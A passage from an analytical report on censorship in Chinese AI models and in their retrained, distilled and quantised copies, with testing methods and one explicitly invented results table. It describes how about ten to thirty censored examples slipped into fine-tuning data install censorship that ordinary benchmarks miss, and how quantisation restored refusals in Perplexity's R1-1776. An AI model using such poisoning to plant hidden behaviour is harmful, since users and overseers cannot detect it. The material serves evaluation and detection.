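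General ability changed little in the published results. The edited GLM 5.1 scored within one to three points of the original on most benchmarks. It lost four points on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and gained about 4.6 on LiveCodeBench. The edited Qwen 3.6 lost about 3.5 points on IFBench, which tests instruction following, and 2.5 on LiveCodeBench.

It isn't clear which step removed the censorship. Frank's work suggests that refusal depends on many components, so removing a few weights may not be enough, and the healing data could have taught the models to answer. Testing each model after the removal and again after the healing would separate the two effects. Multiverse describes its work as technically neutral, but the healing stage, like writing new answers, depends on what text the company chose.

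### Restored facts or a new slant

Supporters of retraining say it gives users facts that the developer had withheld. Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", and Multiverse says it restores factual capability. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* also approves of R1-1776, but because the model now reflects the user's values instead of the developer's. These are separate defences, because the user's values bear on a judgement about Taiwan's proper status but not on whether a date or a death toll is correct.

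The objection to retraining is that it replaces one developer's political choices with another's, but choosing what to correct doesn't make the corrections false. Perplexity chose the 300 topics, all censored in China, and the answers to learn from, but it didn't do the same for subjects on which American models are evasive. Microsoft chose which refusals to remove and which to add. Still, if R1 denies that the camps in Xinjiang exist and the retrained model describes them accurately, the retrained model's answer is better, even if an American company paid for it.

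The evidence partly supports both sides. R1-1776 answers far more questions than R1 did, and many of its answers are presumably true. But its errors about Qin Yongmin exaggerate his prominence as an opponent of the government, as we would expect if the model had learned a story about dissidents along with the facts. This is only one example, though, and the accuracy judgements didn't record whether errors favoured the Chinese government or its critics.

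Matched questions can separate the two explanations. Meyer tried a simple version for Fortune, with a pair of questions about Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The software company CTGT built a larger set to test whether a model trained on DeepSeek V4 Flash's outputs would inherit its censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT used 152 pairs, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention China. CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* explains that the pairs distinguish a general reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects from reluctance about one country.

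Questions that test a retrained model for a new slant should cover several governments, including that of the country where the model was retrained. A tester could pair a question about the famine of the Great Leap Forward with one about the Bengal famine of 1943 under British rule, and a question about the camps in Xinjiang with one about the American internment of Japanese Americans. Some questions should have true answers that favour the Chinese government. A model slanted against that government might accept the false rumour of September 2022 that the army had placed Xi under house arrest.

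The tester then counts false claims in both directions and calculates

B = (A_China − F_China) − (A_other − F_other)

where *A* is the percentage of answers with a false claim against the government in question, and *F* is the percentage with a false claim in its favour. A positive *B* means that the model's errors are harsher on China than on the other countries. In these invented results, *A* is 4% and *F* is 3% for the other countries throughout:

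| Answers about China | Checked facts stated | *F* | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25% | 30% | 2% | −29 |
| Retraining restored the facts | 85% | 3% | 3% | −1 |
| Retraining added a new slant | 60% | 1% | 20% | +18 |

Both retrained models would pass a refusal test, and their answers contain more facts than the original's, so the tester can tell them apart only by the direction of their errors. The tester should also calculate *B* with each of the other countries, since a model's answers could be fair to China and Britain but lenient towards the United States.

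Detecting a small slant would require a large test. If the true rate of false claims against the Chinese government rose from 5% to 10%, it would take about 435 independent answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. CTGT used models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as judges, which reduces the influence of any one company, but all four companies are American. Checked lists of facts and human raters from several countries would make it easier to notice errors that American models share.

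Even this test can't determine how a model should describe a dispute over values. Two answers about Taiwan may contain the same facts and differ only in whether they call the island a country. For such questions, a tester can check whether the model applies the same standard to comparable cases, such as Kosovo, and report the model's wording.

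## Retesting distilled, compressed and further-trained copies

Few people run the exact file that a developer tested. The full R1 needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so most users choose a smaller or compressed copy. When Willison (2025) tried Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, he downloaded a 4-bit version of 4.3 gigabytes, whereas a version with 16 bits per weight would take up about 16 gigabytes. Perplexity's retrained R1-1776 also has a smaller version with 70 billion parameters. Featherless, a hosting company, lists it at 8 bits (*r1 1776 distill llama 70b*, 2025), and LM Studio offers compressed files of it to home users (*r1 1776 distill llama 70b*).

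A distilled model is trained on the original model's replies, so what it inherits depends on which replies were included. Quantisation rounds the existing weights, and further training adjusts them to fit new examples. Each change can remove censorship, leave it in place or bring it back, so testers can't assume that a result for the original model also holds for a copy.

### Why the results for R1's distilled models disagree

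DeepSeek trained its six distilled models on about 800,000 samples. Four studies have tested some or all of them for censorship.

| Study | Models tested | Questions | Reasoning skipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | all six | 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored | in 0–0.07% of replies, counting only censored ones | 0.15–0.30% of replies censored |
| Cyberey and Evans | Qwen-based: 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | 1,455 sensitive prompts from two public collections | in 60–75% of replies (2–3% on harmless prompts) | 25–44% of replies refused |
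| Rager and colleagues | Llama-based: 70 billion | requests written by the model itself, many in Chinese | in 96% of refusals | refusals across all the groups of Chinese political topics |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Llama-based: 70 billion | early trials on censored topics | – | far fewer falsehoods than R1 |

The refusal rates in the second row are about a hundred times the censorship rates in the first. The cause could be the scoring, the prompts or the chat template.

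Differences in scoring explain little of the gap. Cyberey and Evans searched for refusal phrases, including ones as broad as "There is no" and "I want to clarify". But this search flagged only about 2% of the replies to harmless prompts, so false alarms can't account for rates of 25–44%. For other experiments in their paper, Naseh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge and told it to pass partial answers, disclaimers and factual errors. With those instructions, it would miss many slanted answers but still count plain refusals.

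The choice of prompts matters more. Most of Cyberey and Evans's prompts come from CCP-Sensitive, a collection written to provoke Chinese models. They include requests for help with a campaign mocking Xi Jinping and with finding health workers who oppose China's COVID-19 policy. American models would probably refuse many of these too, as o3-mini-high did with what seems to be a version of the same collection. Naseh and colleagues filtered harmful prompts out of their own set.

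This could explain many of the refusals, but not the skipped reasoning. In the same test, the distilled models skipped their reasoning on only 2–5% of plainly harmful prompts. Every prompt in *R1dacted* had produced an empty trace in R1 itself, so these prompts should also have been likely to produce empty traces.

The remaining possible explanation is the chat template. Cyberey and Evans ended theirs directly after the opening think tag, so the model could generate either a single or a double line break. A template that adds the single line break makes the model start reasoning. Naseh and colleagues don't say which template they used for the distilled models, but they found almost no empty traces, which is the result a forced line break would produce.

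The figures from Cyberey and Evans allow a rough check. Nearly all the refusals they counted came with an empty trace. The table shows how rare refusals were when the models did reason. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Distilled model | Replies with reasoning | Refusals among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 585 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 7 billion | 360 | 14 | 3.9% |
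| 32 billion | 367 | 29 | 7.9% |

If a template had forced the models to reason about every prompt, and they had then refused at these rates, most of the refusals would have disappeared. The smallest model would have matched the result in *R1dacted*, and the other two would have refused more often, perhaps because the prompts were harsher. However, the models may have reasoned mainly about the milder prompts, so the true refusal rates with a forced line break could be higher.

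The most likely explanation is therefore that the template accounts for most of the gap and the prompts for much of the rest. This is an inference from the published methods, and no study has tested it directly. A tester could check it in four runs by trying both prompt sets with both templates on the 7-billion-parameter model.

If the explanation is right, *R1dacted*'s comparison of the full R1 with the distilled models may have measured a difference in templates as well as weights. The full R1 could evidently leave its trace empty, while the distilled models almost never did.

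Casademunt and colleagues' finding is easier to reconcile with the others because it concerns falsehoods. A model that refuses to answer makes no false claims, so the Llama-based model could refuse many questions and still state fewer falsehoods than R1. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that it may be more truthful because DeepSeek built it on an uncensored Llama model. *R1dacted* gives weak support for this: the Llama-based 70B model censored about 15 of the 10,030 replies, and the Qwen-based 32B model about 30. But being built on Llama didn't prevent the refusals that Rager and colleagues found.

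Those refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training data. The distilled models often use R1's exact stock sentence about being "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". Three studies print examples from Qwen-based and Llama-based models, and two unrelated base models are unlikely to have arrived at the same sentence independently. Naseh and colleagues also think it plausible that DeepSeek included some censored samples in that data, though they leave the question open.

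### Thirty examples about Taiwan

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites Naseh and colleagues as showing that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it, but their tests of DeepSeek's own distilled models found almost no transfer. In a separate experiment, they showed that a developer can transfer censorship with very few examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning samples and up to 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. They then tested it on 200 other Taiwan questions and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. With ten censored examples, or 1% of the training data, the model censored its replies to 82% of the questions. With 30, it censored 191 of its 200 replies, or 95.5%.

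The censorship also spread beyond Taiwan. On 200 questions from ten other sensitive categories, the censorship rate rose with the number of Taiwan examples, though less steeply. DeepSeek's own distilled models show similar spillover. When Cyberey and Evans asked the 7-billion-parameter model how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, without mentioning China, it skipped its reasoning and wrote that "in China, we adhere to the core socialist values".

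Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original Qwen model) | 16.7 | 33.8 | 77.0 |
| 1,000 reasoning samples | 16.7 | 41.9 | 84.6 |
| the same plus 10 censored replies | 20.0 | 44.9 | 81.0 |
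| the same plus 30 censored replies | 20.0 | 43.4 | 81.2 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there is a single problem. The censored examples may have slightly lowered scores on MATH-500, where all six versions with them scored below the version without any. If the examples had no effect, the version without them would still score highest of the seven by chance one time in seven. Even if the loss is real, the censored models remained better at mathematics than the original model.

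Naseh and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing ten examples:

- **Random:** they drew ten censored replies about Taiwan at random, all of them official statements. The trained model censored 82% of the test questions.
- **Diverse:** GPT-4.1 divided the Taiwan questions into ten narrower subjects, and they took one clearly worded question from each. The rate was 84.5%.
- **Refusal only:** they replaced the official statements with the same stock refusal each time. The rate was 98.5%.

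The first two rates differ by only five questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. The advantage of refusals is much larger, and ten of them worked about as well as 30 official statements. Naseh and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise. The judge may also have contributed, because a poor imitation of an official statement might pass as a partial answer, but a stock refusal can't. The paper reports only one result for each method, so some of the difference could come from variation between training runs.

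A developer who trains on a Chinese model's outputs should therefore search the data for empty traces and stock phrases instead of just reading a sample. If 1,010 training examples include ten censored ones, someone who reads 100 at random will miss all ten about 35% of the time.

### DeepSeek-V3's lower rate

DeepSeek-V3's results help show how much censorship varies between closely related models, although V3 is not a copy of R1. Of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, V3 gave a template answer to 1,296 (12.92%) and refused 48 (0.48%). As with R1, outright refusals were only a small share of the censored replies. V3 writes no reasoning trace, so Naseh and colleagues had to classify its replies by their content alone.

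The test favours V3 because it uses only prompts that R1 censors. A set built from prompts that V3 censors would favour R1 instead. Selecting prompts that R1 censors also distorts the language comparison and the distilled models' rates in *R1dacted*.

But selection is unlikely to explain all of V3's lower rate. R1 censored nearly nine in ten of the questions that GPT-4o wrote, so it answered too few for V3 to have censored many more among them. Still, 13.4% isn't V3's general rate of censorship, and Perplexity's own test gave a much higher figure.

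### Perplexity's model at 8 bits

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists compression among the methods that have produced versions of R1 without political refusals. Compression here means removing selected parameters, which is how Multiverse Computing describes its method. Ordinary quantisation instead rounds the weights without selecting among them, and in the one documented case it brought the refusals back.

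In its model card *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, Perplexity makes the same promises for the 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 as for the full model. Rager and colleagues tested an 8-bit and a 16-bit copy of this version with their crawler, which gets a model to list forbidden subjects and then checks whether it refuses them. The 8-bit copy refused requests in ten groups of China-related topics, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, COVID-19 and censorship itself, while the 16-bit copy refused none of the ten. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and gave DeepSeek's stock refusal, but the 16-bit copy reasoned and described the protests.

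The restored censorship was slightly narrower than in DeepSeek's own 70B model, which also refused requests about protests and subversive content. The 8-bit copy's list of forbidden subjects includes Falun Gong, the fallen politician Bo Xilai and anything that could undermine "the core values of socialism". One entry about regional inequality blames the central government for neglecting local economies. It reads more like an answer from the retrained model than a forbidden topic, so some effects of the retraining seem to remain.

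Rager and colleagues also saw similar censorship in Perplexity's API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that it ran a quantised version of R1-1776, although the company had evaluated the unquantised one. The problem was fixed by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues later reported no censored replies from R1-1776 through the same API. They don't say when they ran their test, but they consulted their web sources on 23 April, so they probably tested the corrected version. If the developer xlr8harder used the API before the fix, quantisation could also explain some of the Chinese refusals he found.

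### Why rounding might restore censorship

Sam Marks, a co-author of the study by Casademunt and colleagues, discusses two possible but untested causes in a forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*. He guesses that the retrained model's ability to answer was fragile enough for rounding errors to break it. The post also suggests that retraining may have moved the weights by less than the rounding step, in which case quantisation would undo the change.

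Rounding weights to 8 bits doesn't erase every small change made by retraining. If 8-bit storage allows only multiples of 0.004, a weight that retraining moved from 0.1010 to 0.1015 rounds to 0.100 both before and after, so the change disappears. But a weight that moved from 0.1018 to 0.1023 rounds to 0.100 before and 0.104 after. When weights are spread evenly between the steps, a shift of 0.0005 pushes one weight in eight over a rounding boundary, and each of those weights moves eight times as far as it did in training. The average change therefore stays the same, but rounding adds noise.

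*Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) provides some evidence for this, although it concerns memorised data, not censorship. It tests whether compressed copies of a small fine-tuned model, Llama-3.2-1B, can reproduce strings planted in the fine-tuning text. A 4-bit copy made with a method called GPTQ kept the changes from fine-tuning almost intact but reproduced none of the 100 strings. An 8-bit copy reproduced the same strings as the 16-bit original. Quantisation can therefore change what a model does without erasing its training, but 8-bit rounding doesn't always have a visible effect.

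The same study found that rounding errors changed at most 0.3% of tokens at positions where the model was almost certain of the next token. This fits Marks's first idea. Suppose that after the opening think tag, the retrained model scores the token that starts its reasoning only 0.2 higher than the token that ends it. If rounding shifts the difference by 0.3 toward the ending token, software that always takes the top token will skip the reasoning. With a lead of 5, the same error would change nothing. Rager and colleagues don't report these scores for R1-1776, so this remains a hypothesis.

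The censored behaviour must already have been present in the 16-bit weights, because rounding can't teach a model DeepSeek's stock refusal. Perplexity describes the model as a Llama version distilled from R1-1776, while Rager and colleagues describe it as a retrained version of DeepSeek's own 70B model. The stock refusal fits the second description better, though it could also have come from censored replies left in Perplexity's training data.

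### Comparing a copy with its original

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the R1-1776 result. The original evidence is also limited because Rager and colleagues compared results from separate crawls, which don't necessarily use the same questions. The printed Tiananmen example and the engineer's confirmation make the effect credible, but they don't show how large it is.

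A replication should give both copies the same questions, with the same template and sampling settings. The tester then looks at the questions on which the copies differ. Let *b* be the number that only the compressed copy censors and *c* the number that only the original censors. If compression makes no difference, each of these questions is equally likely to fall on either side. The chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction, is

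p = 2 × Σ (from k = 0 to the smaller of b and c) C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c)

when *b* and *c* differ. *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Suppose that on 300 questions the compressed copy censors 12 that the original answers, while the original censors two that the copy answers. Then *p* is about 0.013, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test needs one verdict per question, such as whether the model censored most of ten replies.

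The result would apply only to the format tested. Featherless serves an 8-bit floating-point copy, while Rager and colleagues used 8-bit integers, and the two formats round weights differently. Testers should also try a 4-bit copy, since many home users run one.

### Products built on Chinese models

There is little direct evidence about censorship in commercial products built on Chinese models. The closest study from 2026 is *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, which tested models on questions about company reports. Eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%, while the other models never refused. Fifteen of the refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which all refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. References to the Hong Kong protests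 also triggered refusals, even in reports from companies outside China.

The study attributes the refusals to content filters, which is probably right for DeepSeek because the researchers used DeepSeek's own service. R1 showed no sign of censorship when Naseh and colleagues had it summarise and translate articles that Chinese censors had deleted. A financial product that runs the downloaded weights might therefore answer all five questions. The overall rate is also a poor guide for a product that deals mainly with Chinese state-owned companies, because such passages would be more common there.

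Whether a product inherits a model's censorship may depend on whether its maker started from the base version or the chat version. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's activations on harmless prompts. The retrained model then matched the chat version on other subjects but still differed sharply on sensitive Chinese ones. When they did the same with Llama 2, the Chinese subjects didn't stand out. This suggests that much of Qwen's special treatment of these subjects came from post-training, so a company that starts from the base version may avoid it. This fits Lin's impression that the Dolphin models, built on Qwen2's base version, were largely uncensored.

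But a base version may also have the problem. The same group of subjects ranked in the top 5% for an older seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model. Haselhorst and colleagues call Qwen's behaviour "deliberately installed", but a difference in activations can't prove that.

A model can also pick up censorship from training on a Chinese model's outputs. CTGT trained GPT-OSS on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash and concluded that the censorship did not transfer. This doesn't contradict the Taiwan experiment if CTGT's training data contained few or no censored replies. A model can also inherit censorship from both its original weights and its later training. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, in which Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Party alignment feature, combines Alibaba's weights with training on R1's outputs. A tester can find out which source is responsible for a censored answer by asking Qwen3-8B,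 R1-0528 and the combined model the same neutral questions, such as whether Taiwan exists as a sovereign nation.

To test a finished product, the tester should put the questions to the product first and then to the downloaded model it uses, if the maker will name that model. If both censor the same questions, the product probably inherited the behaviour from the weights. If only the product censors them, the cause is more likely to be a filter, the system prompt, quantisation or the maker's own training. If only the downloaded model censors them, something the maker added has removed the censorship, and the tester should repeat the questions after each update.
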